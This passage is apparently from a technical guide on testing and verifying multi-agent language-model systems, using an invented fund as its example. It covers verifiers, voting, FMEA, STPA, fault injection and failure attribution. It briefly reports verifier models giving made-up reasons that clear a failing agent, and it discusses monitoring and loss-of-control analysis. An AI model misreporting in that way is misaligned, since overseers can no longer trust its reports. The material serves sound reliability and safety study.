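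In one example of monoculture collapse, a bank uses five agents to detect fraud, all built on the same language model. Criminals word transactions in a way that this model consistently misreads. All five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. In an example of conformity, several agents plan a product launch. One argues early for an aggressive social-media campaign, and the others go along with it and drop trade shows and business partnerships, which would have suited the market better.

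A shared blind spot and conformity can look identical in a final report, so the fund can tell them apart only if it keeps the agents' first answers. Suppose three agents wrongly conclude that Arden's leases don't count as debt. If all three gave that answer before they communicated, they share a blind spot. If one originally counted the leases and changed its answer without new evidence, it conformed.

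To limit conformity, agents should submit their answers before they see one another's answers or the orchestrator's view. The same applies to votes. Reid and colleagues note that agents can conform whenever they see how others have voted. An agent that later changes its answer should have to name the evidence that led to the change. These measures don't help when the agents share a blind spot, and finding one takes a different kind of check, such as a program, another data source or a person.

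Rising confidence is not a sign that a group is getting closer to the truth. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, the agents' stated confidence rose by 10 points out of 100 when the group ended up wrong and by 6 points when it ended up right. Groups that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for those that needed more rounds. This suggests that early private agreement is better evidence of a correct answer than agreement after a long debate. It doesn't show that further discussion did harm, because the slower groups probably had harder questions.

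### A checking procedure

A verifier told only to "check this report" may focus on whether the report is plausible. It is better to split the work into five checks and start with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | What to ask | Who should do it | What it could catch in Arden's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Is every required output there, with its units, date and status? | A program | The debt table has no row for guarantees |
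| Source | Does the source support the claim? | An agent that hasn't seen the worker's answer | The accounts show $412 million, but the report has $142 million |
| Arithmetic | Do the totals and formulas give the same result again? | A program | The debts add up to $402 million, not $412 million |
| Consistency | Do the parts agree and use the same assumptions? | A program for figures, an agent for text | One rate assumes 2% inflation and another assumes 4% |
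| Fitness | Does the result answer the original question? | A person or agent with the original request | The report values the shares but never considers whether Arden can repay |

For the source check, the agent should receive a question such as "What were Arden's total debts on 30 June 2026?" and find the figure itself. If it receives the $142 million figure instead, it may look for that number, find it in last year's column and approve it.

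The agent that checks whether the result answers the user's question needs the original request. If it is given only the orchestrator's plan, it can confirm that the workers carried out the plan but not that the plan answered the question. This check also has to come after the results are combined, because every part of a report can be correct even if the report as a whole answers a different question.

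When an output fails a check, the system should return it to the agent that produced it and name the specific fault. "The total doesn't match the rows" is more useful than "Please improve this table".

An agent's verdicts also need testing against known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues used strong models' answers as the answer key for grading other models, and found that this inflated the scores of weaker models, particularly those from the same company. When the grader and the model being graded chose the same wrong answer, the grader marked it as correct. The grader also marked down models better than itself, because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong.

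### What a verifier adds

The eight-part study described earlier, in which each part is right 95% of the time, succeeds 66% of the time. Suppose a verifier checks every part, catches 80% of the errors and sends each faulty part back once. The fund accepts the second attempt, which is also right 95% of the time. Each part is then right with a probability of

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and the whole study succeeds 0.988⁸, or about 91%, of the time. This is a large gain for little extra work, because on average the verifier sends back only one part in every three studies.

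The calculation assumes that the verifier never rejects correct work, that it can catch any kind of error, and that a worker's second attempt is as good as its first. The table relaxes these assumptions, one at a time and then together.

| Verifier | Each part right | Whole study right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 66% |
| Catches 80% of errors, with one retry | 98.8% | 91% |
| Also rejects 10% of correct parts | 98.3% | 87% |
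| Can't detect 30% of errors, and catches 80% of the rest | 97.7% | 83% |
| Catches 80% of errors, but the retry corrects only half of them | 97.0% | 78% |
| All three problems | 95.9% | 72% |

False alarms do harm because redoing a correct part sometimes makes it wrong. They also more than triple the number of retries, to about one per study. The undetectable errors are those that the worker and verifier share, perhaps because they run on the same model. The failed retries have a similar cause. If asking a model again usually produces the same mistake, as Li and Hai found, sending the work back to the same worker won't help much unless the verifier explains the fault or another agent takes over.

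When all three problems occur, the verifier raises the success rate by only six points. Before it relies on the 91%, the fund should measure how often its verifier misses errors, how often it rejects correct work, and how often retries succeed.

The fund must also decide what to do if the second attempt fails the check. With the verifier that rejects 10% of correct parts but has neither of the other problems, if the fund accepts every second attempt without checking it, 87% of the studies are right and 13% contain a mistake. If the fund instead checks the second attempt and stops the study after another rejection, 79% are right, 14% stop and just under 8% contain a mistake. A fund that loses more from a bad purchase than from a missed one might prefer the second policy.

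The same choice arises when several verifiers vote. Requiring all five to approve a trade stops more bad trades but also more good ones. Li and Hai found that setting the required number of approvals according to the costs of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting reduced the total loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for correlated errors increased the reduction to 16%. Most of the benefit therefore came from weighing the two mistakes, which the fund can do without measuring correlations.

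### A promise of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for voting. The system it describes, from the company Lyzr, is meant to meet Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

The system cuts a task into small actions that each have one right answer. It has five agents carry out each action, groups their answers by meaning and takes the largest group. If that group contains less than 60% of the answers, the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13.

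If each agent is wrong with probability *p* and errors are independent, the chance that a majority of *n* agents is wrong is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* above *n* ÷ 2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* agents are wrong. With an error rate of 5%, this gives 0.116% for five agents. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million for 13 agents, which they describe as a 14,700-fold improvement over one agent.

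This figure appears to have been calculated rather than measured. According to an appendix, the error rates follow directly from the formula. The paper doesn't report how many actions were tested or how many errors were found. Confirming a rate as low as 3.4 per million with 95% confidence would have required testing about 880,000 actions without an error. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1.0 per million, not 3.4.

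The calculation depends on independence, which the paper justifies by the use of different random seeds and sampling settings. It reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, far lower than most of the measurements above. Even that is too high. The paper's own bound for correlated errors is

error rate ≤ (1 − *r*) × (rate if independent) + *r* × *p*

With *r* at 0.08 and *p* at 5%, the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than 1,000 times the target. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, the bound would be about 20,000 per million, compared with 50,000 for a single agent. These are upper limits, so the actual rates could be lower, but the bound can't support the claim.

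Patel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the method tolerates a correlation of about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra mistake. Solving their bound for the correlation with 13 agents gives a maximum of about 0.00005, but their formula gives one minus that number.

The rule for adding agents is another problem, because three matching answers out of five make up 60%, which is enough for the system to accept them without adding more agents. On a yes-or-no question, where all wrong answers match, the error rate would still be 0.116%, or about 1,200 errors per million, even if the agents' errors were completely independent. In one of the paper's case studies, the system did add agents after a three-to-two split, so the rule in use may have been stricter. Requiring four of the five to agree would still let through about 30 errors per million.

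Voting can still remove random mistakes, and a split vote is a useful warning. The system added agents for about 11% of the actions, and the fund could send such cases to a person. But the paper acknowledges that voting can't correct an error that all the agents share. If the software that converts Arden's accounts to text swaps the two columns of debts, all 13 agents may report $142 million, with no split vote to warn the fund.

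## Analysing and testing the system before use

A fund can calculate what a verifier or a vote should achieve, but it has to test its agents to find out what they do. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on automated testing, describes two difficulties. The details of what each agent should do are usually scattered across prompts, code comments and settings files, so a tester may not know what counts as a fault. The agents can also behave in too many ways for a tester to check them all. The fund therefore has to decide which failures to look for before it starts testing.

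### The Gradient Institute's method

Reid and colleagues' 2025 guide for the Gradient Institute covers working out what could go wrong and measuring how likely it is. It leaves each organisation to judge how much harm a failure would do and whether to accept the risk. The guide names six failure modes and suggests ways to test for them, which the table adapts to the invented fund.

| Failure mode | A test for the fund |
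|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Plant a wrong debt figure, add up the cost of the trades that follow, and time how long a person takes to trace them back to it |
| Communication failures between agents | Use an ambiguous term in a message and count how often the recipient asks what it means |
| Monoculture collapse | Give every agent the same unfamiliar cases and see whether they make the same mistakes |
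| Conformity bias | Show an agent made-up answers from its colleagues and count how often it abandons a correct answer |
| Deficient theory of mind | Have each agent predict what the others will do next, then compare the predictions with what they do |
| Mixed motives | Simulate several months of trading and compare each agent's own score with the fund's profit |

A test can give precise results and still mislead, so the guide also covers *validity*, meaning whether a test measures what it should and supports the decision that depends on it. Suppose the fund gives its agents 50 old questions about large technology companies and counts how often they agree. Each of the guide's five kinds of validity gives a different reason to doubt this test.

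- **Content validity** concerns coverage. The test includes no banks, no small companies and no companies in financial trouble.
- **Construct validity** concerns what the score means. Agents can agree on a wrong answer, so agreement is a poor measure of accuracy.
- **Criterion validity** concerns whether the score matches a trusted standard or real results. The fund doesn't know whether teams that score well go on to recommend better investments.
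- **External validity** concerns other settings. The agents may behave differently with live data and a deadline.
- **Consequential validity** concerns the effects of using the score. If it is misleading, the fund may trade $100 million on the strength of it.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each of which exposes the organisation to more harm than the one before. If the results of two stages conflict, the organisation should find out why before it continues.

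| Stage | What the fund does | What this can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Runs the agents in an invented market | How errors spread and how agents react to one another, over many cheap runs | How often failures will happen in a real market |
| Sandbox | Gives the agents live data but sends their orders to a dummy broker | Whether the tools, limits and records work together | How real brokers and markets respond to the orders |
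| Pilot | Lets the agents trade $1 million, with a person approving every order | How the system copes with real prices, delays and rejected orders | How it behaves with more money and less supervision |
| Monitored use | Lets the agents trade the whole fund, with limits and alarms | How often failures happen in practice, including some that nobody expected | That a failure nobody has seen yet won't happen |

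Simulations need to run for a long time because an agent's choices depend on its history. Two agents that cooperate on the first day may be working against each other after a month. The guide also suggests rewording the prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the results depend on the exact wording. Changing a prompt, adding a tool or updating the model in effect creates a different agent, so the tests need to be repeated.

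The pilot can make the system look better than it is, because the person who approves each order may also fix coordination problems that will return when that person leaves.

### Listing how each part can fail

Two methods from safety engineering can help the fund decide what to test. Engineers use them for aircraft and medical devices, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that people who build products with machine learning seldom look for hazards in advance.

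In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part, listing the ways each part can fail, the effects of each failure and how it can be detected. Many analysts also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*. Here is part of an analysis of the fund's execution agent, with invented scores.

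| Fault | Effect | Means of detection | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never places an approved order | The fund misses a $500 profit | Daily list of open orders | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Reads "$70,000" as 70,000 shares | The fund buys $7 million of shares at $100 each | Size limit in the order software | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Repeats an order after a lost confirmation | The fund holds $140,000 of shares instead of $70,000 | Comparison with the broker's records | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

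The missed $500 profit ranks above the mistaken $7 million purchase because the scores are *ordinal*, meaning they give an order but not a quantity. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Raising the occurrence score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, whereas raising severity from 9 to 10 adds only 11%, even though that might be the difference between a large loss and the end of the fund.

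Actual quantities can reverse the ranking. Suppose the mistaken purchase would cost $200,000 to undo, happens once in 5,000 orders and escapes detection 20% of the time. The expected loss is $200,000 ÷ 5,000 × 0.2, or $8 an order. If the missed trade costs $500, happens once in 100 orders and escapes detection 30% of the time, the expected loss is only $1.50 an order. The fund should use measured frequencies and costs where it has them, and deal with every very severe failure whatever the product of its scores. The scores are also subjective. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) proposes calculating them with software to reduce this problem. Software may score more consistently, but multiplying the scores still wouldn't give a meaningful number.

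FMEA has recently been applied to language-model agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version that lists the causes, warning signs and controls for each failure, and adds communication failures and collective behaviour for multi-agent systems. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use FMEA to assign one of four severity levels to each warning from a system of agents that audits company documents. They send only the top two levels to a person. In their test, people would have had to review 243 warnings, while software tracked another 10,210. This saves a lot of work, but is worthwhile only if the lower levels contain nothing serious. The test used synthetic documents, and most of the authors work for Reins AI, a vendor.

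*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that FMEA concentrates on individual components and functions. This is its main limitation for a multi-agent system, because an analyst who asks how the risk agent can fail, and then how the execution agent can fail, may never consider a loss that happens while both work properly.

### Asking when each action is unsafe

In *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), the analyst identifies the losses that the fund wants to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then maps which parts of the system control which others and what feedback the controlling parts receive. According to Nancy Leveson in the *STPA Handbook*, the method is based on a model in which accidents can have causes other than component failures. In the fund, the risk agent controls the execution agent by granting or refusing approval, and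 the execution agent controls the fund's holdings by placing orders.

The analyst then considers each control action in turn. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways an action can be unsafe. The table applies them to placing an approved order.

| Question | Unsafe case | A rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| What if the action is missing? | The agent never places a sale that would bring the fund's bank shares back under their limit | Software alerts a person when an approved sale stays open for 10 minutes |
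| What if it is wrong? | The agent places an order after the risk agent has withdrawn its approval | Software checks the approval at the moment of the order |
| What if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order? | The agent buys Arden shares before the broker has accepted the bet against the rival | Software holds back the purchase until the broker accepts |
| What if it lasts too long or stops too soon? | The agent keeps buying after the reason for the purchase has gone | A portfolio agent can cancel the rest of an order |

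Buying for too long can happen without a fault in any agent. Suppose the risk agent approves a $6 million purchase of Arden shares. The execution agent spreads the purchase evenly between 10:00 and 16:00, as its instructions require, to avoid pushing up the price. At 13:00 Arden loses its court case and must repay $100 million instead of $40 million by the end of 2027. The news agent reports this immediately, and the portfolio agent rightly decides that the fund shouldn't own the shares. But the design gives the portfolio agent no way to cancel an order in progress, so the execution agent buys another $3 million of shares.

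A list of component faults could easily omit this case because no component is faulty. An analyst using STPA asks when continued buying would be unsafe, which agent would have that information, and whether that agent could stop the buying. The answers reveal the missing cancel message. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise says of AI in general that each system can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

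The final step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which analyses a coding agent, separates cases in which the controller gives an unsafe command from cases in which a sound command doesn't arrive or take effect. If the fund adds a cancel message, it also has to ask what happens when the message arrives late.

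Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, show how an analysis of this kind can lead to rules that software enforces. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books a medical appointment that overlaps with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues about the appointment. The analysis produces two requirements: emails must not reveal private details, and the agent must notify everyone affected by a change. Doshi and colleagues turn these into rules about which data may reach each tool and which tool calls must follow others. A program outside the agent would check each call and block it, allow it or ask the user.

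They tested the rules in a formal model, using a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is strong evidence about the model, but in a working system the rules would also depend on somebody labelling private data correctly. The example also has only one agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is somewhat closer to the fund. It applies STPA to a pipeline in which a language model drafts a safety analysis, other components check the draft and vote on it, a gate controls its release, and an engineer oversees the process. One hazard is that a report goes out with unresolved errors.

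STPA takes a lot of work, and it identifies what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) attempts to calculate the risk that remains after safeguards, but its main theorem doesn't yet cover multi-agent systems. For now, the fund has to measure how often failures occur.

### Planting a fault on purpose

Fault injection makes a rare failure happen on demand, so that the fund can see what its agents do next. To test how the agents respond to the misread debt figure, the fund could follow these steps.

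1. Choose one plausible fault. Here, Arden's debt of $412 million becomes $142 million, and nothing else in the report changes.
2. Fix the starting state. Every run uses the same accounts, prices, cash balance, briefs and model versions, with a dummy broker.
3. Inject the fault at one handover, when the filings agent sends its report to the orchestrator.
4. Repeat the run many times, because the agents' responses vary.
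5. Record which agents use the wrong figure, which ones question it, whether any of them corrects it, and what the fund buys.
6. Compare the results with runs that start from the same state without the fault.

The table shows invented results for 100 runs of each kind.

| Result | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| A portfolio agent uses the wrong figure | 0 | 83 |
| An agent questions the debt figure | 4 | 31 |
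| An agent corrects the figure before any order | – | 12 |
| The fund buys Arden shares | 6 | 71 |

The fund buys the shares in 6% of runs even without the fault, so the fault adds 65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Without this comparison, the fund might blame the fault for all 71 purchases.

The fund should count questions and corrections separately, because agents in this example question the figure in 31 runs but correct it in only 12. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the error. Counting every flag as a success would have made those systems look much safer than they were.

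The comparison can go wrong in several ways. Editing a text may affect the agents even if the edit introduces no error, so *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) includes a control that changes only how a prompt is presented and another that restores the original. It also uses a separate judge to assess the final answer and hides the correct answer from the agents doing the task. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) makes the planted error look valid so that a simple format check can't catch it.

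Two runs with the same fault and the same result can also fail for different reasons. As *SSCBench* (2026) points out, an agent may see the correct figure before it acts on the wrong one, only afterwards, or never. An agent that buys the shares after seeing the correct debt figure has failed to use the evidence it had, while an agent that never saw the figure may have needed another source. The fund should record whether and when the agent saw the correct figure.

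*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. The tool marks each fault in the same kind of trace that a normal run produces. This makes faulty and normal runs easier to compare, though the tool doesn't yet compare them automatically.

Fault injection is uninformative if the system barely works. Boston and colleagues planted errors in their auditing agents' documents and, across 220 runs, couldn't distinguish the runs with errors from the clean ones. The bad connections between the system's parts hid the effect of the planted errors. The fund should get its clean runs working before it injects faults.

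### How many runs are enough

Suppose the fund runs its system 300 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For *n* runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

A failure rate of 1% might still be far too high. If the fund places 20 orders a day, or 5,000 a year, it would have 50 failures a year. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

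A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the developers then repair the fault, they should start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different system. Deleting the failed run and keeping the other 299 would overstate the evidence for the repaired version.

Runs that share a company or a set of documents aren't fully independent. If the fund tests 30 companies 10 times each, and the correlation between results for the same company is 0.5, the earlier formula for correlated opinions gives 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. The upper bound is then roughly 5%, not 1%. Testing 300 different companies once each would give much better evidence.

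Comparing two versions of a system also takes many runs. If a new brief cuts the failure rate from 5% to 3%, the fund needs about 1,500 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Reid and colleagues warn that repeating normal runs is a poor way to find rare failures, and they recommend deliberately stressing the system. Fault injection also lets the fund measure separately how often an agent makes an error and how much that error raises the chance of a bad purchase. Suppose the filings agent misreads the debt in one study out of 200, and each misreading adds 65 percentage points to the chance of a bad purchase. Misreadings would then cause a bad purchase in about one study out of 300 (0.005 × 0.65). The fund can estimate how often misreadings occur by checking the filings agent alone, which costs much less than running all nine agents. The result depends on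 the assumption that a planted error has the same effect as a natural one.

### Allowing for the gap between simulation and use

Real failure rates may be higher than simulated ones. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate by a *safety factor*. For example, a simulated rate of 0.2% and a factor of 5 would give an estimate of 1%. They advise a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and a larger factor for a simulation of something complex.

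This is a reasonable way to be cautious, but any particular factor is hard to justify. Bridge engineers can base theirs on material tests and records of past collapses. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that little data exists on real failures of agent systems, and they give no numbers for the factor.

The method also doesn't work when the simulation shows no failures, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The fund could instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 runs without a failure, that bound is about 1%, so with a factor of 5 the fund would plan for a failure rate of up to 5%. This still doesn't cover kinds of failure that the simulation leaves out, such as a broker accepting an order and later cancelling it.

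A pilot can help estimate the factor. If a minor failure, such as a late order, happens in 2% of simulated orders and in 6 of the first 100 real ones, the factor appears to be 3. But with only 100 orders, the real rate could plausibly be between 2% and 13%, so the factor could be between 1 and 6. Rare, serious failures also may not increase in the same proportion as common, minor ones.

### Predicting failures from the design

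Testing would take less work if developers could tell from a design how it will fail. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote down predictions for five designs before testing them. Their agents estimated probabilities for 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and no web search, and the questions were settled after the model's training data ended.

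They scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Calibration error is high if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen only half the time. Discrimination is high if a forecaster gives clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

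| Design | Predicted calibration error | Predicted discrimination | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents, averaged | Moderate | High | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| Debate | Improves over the rounds | Declines over the rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | Low | Moderate | 0.025 | 0.112 |
| Sequence of three stages | Depends on the first stage | Depends on the first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 |
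| Agents that continue until they agree | Very low | Very low | 0.026 | 0.094 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of their five predictions as upheld, which seems generous. They include the prediction for agents that continue until they agree, although it said calibration error would be very low and this design had the highest. That prediction was relative to the value the agents converged on, which makes it hard to test, and only the low discrimination clearly came true. They also count the debate prediction as at least partly upheld, but it was about changes from round to round, and they report only the final values. The prediction for the sequence would fit either a good or a bad result unless somebody measured the first stage separately. The prediction for the orchestrator was wrong about calibration. Only the prediction for independent agents fits fairly well.

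The differences between the designs may also be due to chance. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the forecasts into ten groups of about ten questions each. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used all ten groups equally would have an expected calibration error of about 0.017. The five designs ranged from 0.013 to 0.026. No two designs had significantly different Brier scores, even before the researchers corrected for making ten comparisons. They estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to distinguish the design whose agents continue until they agree from the other designs, but that some other comparisons would need up to about 2,500.

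On one question about the oil price in April, where the correct answer was yes, the debating agents ended at a 12% probability of yes and the agents that had to agree ended at 15%, while the other designs gave 55% to 85%. This fits the idea that discussion can suppress a correct minority, but it is one of three cases that the researchers chose because the designs disagreed most.

The paper therefore shows that testers can use a system's design to identify specific failures to test for, but it doesn't show that they can predict which ones will occur or how often. Most research reaches the fund's portfolio agents only through the orchestrator, so the fund's tests should include lost and altered messages at that point, as Zhou and colleagues did in their 29,000 runs.

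### Release criteria for the fund

The fund should set its criteria before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to adjust them to match. It can base them on the losses it is willing to bear. Suppose it will accept losses of $20,000 a year from failed orders, and each failure costs $2,000 on average. That allows 10 failures a year, or 0.2% if the fund places 5,000 orders a year. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 independent test orders without a failure, or 4,500 with a safety factor of 3.

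| To begin | The fund must first meet these criteria |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Software enforces a rule against every unsafe action on the STPA list, or a named person has accepted the risk in writing |
| Sandbox | The team beats a single agent with the same budget by more than the margin of error. At each handover, 60 runs with a planted error lead to no bad orders |
| Pilot | The dummy broker receives 4,500 independent orders without a failure. The software blocks every test order that lacks an approval or a cash reservation |
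| Monitored use | The pilot completes 300 real orders without breaking a limit. In a rehearsal, a person stops all trading within one minute |

The 60 runs at each handover give an upper bound of 5% on the chance that an error there leads to a bad order. If the filings agent misreads one debt figure in 200, those errors would lead to a bad order in at most about one study in 4,000. The pilot takes longest, because 300 orders at five a day take 12 weeks.

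Once the agents are trading the whole fund, software should compare the fund's records with the broker's every day and stop trading if they differ. After any change to a model, a brief or a tool, the fund should repeat the simulation and sandbox tests before the new version places a real order. If the agents break a limit, the fund should go back to having a person approve every order until it finds the cause.

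## Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose the invented fund's tests miss a fault, and the fund pays too much for shares in Arden Tools. Someone then has to find out which agent went wrong and at which step, which is called *failure attribution*. The last agent to act is often not the one at fault, because the execution agent may have correctly placed an order that depended on a much earlier mistake.

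If the failure happened in a test, the test could be at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a language model that checks for this by running code and reading error logs. Its best version scored 0.833 for agreement with human judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the test and gave plausible but made-up reasons why the agent was not at fault.

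### Tracing one bad purchase

The fund should save the trace before anybody repairs or restarts the system. The trace needs to include what each agent read and wrote, its instructions, its tool results and its model version. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected such traces with a program that copied every request and reply between the agents and the language model. When they removed the agents' inputs and the descriptions of the task and system, an automated investigator's accuracy fell from 66% to 54% at naming the responsible agent and from 30% to 17% at naming the exact step.

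Next, the investigator works backwards from the bad order and notes which earlier output each decision used. In this invented run, the fund has added a verifier, and five steps stand out.

| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | News agent | Gave the wrong start date for Arden's new finance director |
| 7 | Filings agent | Copied a debt of $142 million from last year's column, when the right figure was $412 million |
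| 11 | Verifier | Looked for $142 million on the cited page, found it and approved it |
| 15 | Portfolio agent | Valued the shares at $117 and proposed buying them at $100 |
| 19 | Execution agent | Bought $5 million of shares that were worth $90 each |

The wrong date is the first error in the trace, but no later decision depended on it. Such harmless errors are common. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the 500 successful debates they examined. The investigator therefore needs to find the first harmful error, which is likely to be at step 7 or step 11.

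To test whether a step caused the failure, the investigator restores the system to its state just before that step, replaces the agent's action with a correct one and reruns everything that follows. This requires a dummy broker and saved copies of the accounts and prices. The replacement must be something the agent could have done with the information it had, such as reporting $412 million. Inserting "Don't buy Arden" would make almost any step look like the cause.

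As with planted faults, the investigator should repeat each test and compare it with reruns that keep the original action. The table gives invented results for 20 reruns of each kind.

| Step | Fund buys when the original action stays | Fund buys when the action is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the wrong date | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 7, the wrong debt | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 11, the mistaken approval | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

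A rerun from step 3 gives the filings agent another chance to read the accounts, and it usually picks the correct column the second time. Without the table's middle column, correcting the date would seem to have prevented the purchase in 19 of 20 reruns.

Finally, the investigator looks for the design fault that let the error through. The trace shows that the orchestrator gave the verifier the $142 million figure to confirm, when it should have asked for the debt without suggesting an answer. The fund should correct the verifier's brief and test it on other companies, with and without a planted column error, because a fix that works only for Arden would prevent few future errors.

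### When blame has no single answer

Correcting either step 7 or step 11 would usually have prevented the purchase, so which agent is to blame depends on the rule. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. They blame the earliest decisive error:

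*t*\* = min {*t* : correcting step *t* makes the run succeed}

Under this rule, the filings agent is at fault. Chen and colleagues instead place the fault at the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the run can still recover until that agent misses it, so under their rule the verifier is at fault. A developer who wants to prevent future failures might blame the orchestrator's brief, since a better brief would help with other companies too.

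In some runs, no single correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose the news agent had also mistaken a renewed contract for a new one, which led the portfolio agent to value Arden's whole business at $1,462 million when it was worth $1,312 million. Arden has 10 million shares, which cost $100 each.

| Errors corrected | Estimated value of a share | Does the fund buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1,462 − 142) ÷ 10 = $132 | Yes |
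| The debt | (1,462 − 412) ÷ 10 = $105 | Yes |
| The contract | (1,312 − 142) ÷ 10 = $117 | Yes |
| Both | (1,312 − 412) ÷ 10 = $90 | No |

Neither error is decisive under the first rule, although both agents made harmful mistakes. When no single correction changes the result, the investigator should test pairs of corrections and record every error that contributed.

Experts also disagree about which steps cause real failures. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 runs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Sometimes the experts disagreed about the right approach. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting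 with code.

Those figures probably overstate the disagreement about the main cause, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators to pick one agent and one step, following a fixed rule. Before any discussion, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

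### How well models find the responsible step

The experts needed about half an hour for each of the longer runs, which explains the interest in automating the work. Zhang and colleagues built Who and When, the first test of how well language models can find the cause of a failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems whose agents take turns, and human experts identified the responsible agent and step in each. The test compared the experts' answers with those of models that read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved it to locate the error.

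Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent that caused the failure, and named the right one in 53.5% of cases. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the exact step where the failure occurred, and was right in 14.2% of cases. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results had improved by 2026, but the studies measure different things.

| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step | Which step is responsible |
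|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% | The earliest decisive error |
| Chen and colleagues, reading the trace | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% | The point where failure became inevitable |
| Chen and colleagues, with replay | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% | The same |

Chen and colleagues used different failures, a different rule for assigning blame and fuller traces, so the rise from 14.2% to 33.3% doesn't show that models have become more than twice as good at the same task. Their investigator also knew the correct answer to the original task, which the fund often wouldn't. Without that answer, accuracy in identifying the responsible step fell to 26.1% when the investigator read the trace and 27.6% when it used replay.

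Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *ReCast*, because they tested their method on Who and When itself. It found the exact step responsible more often than the next best method they tried, by 5.65 percentage points on the automatically designed systems and 9.19 points on the hand-designed ones. The method ranks steps by the internal signals a language model produces as it reads the trace. A small network learns from 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs which signals tend to mark the responsible step.

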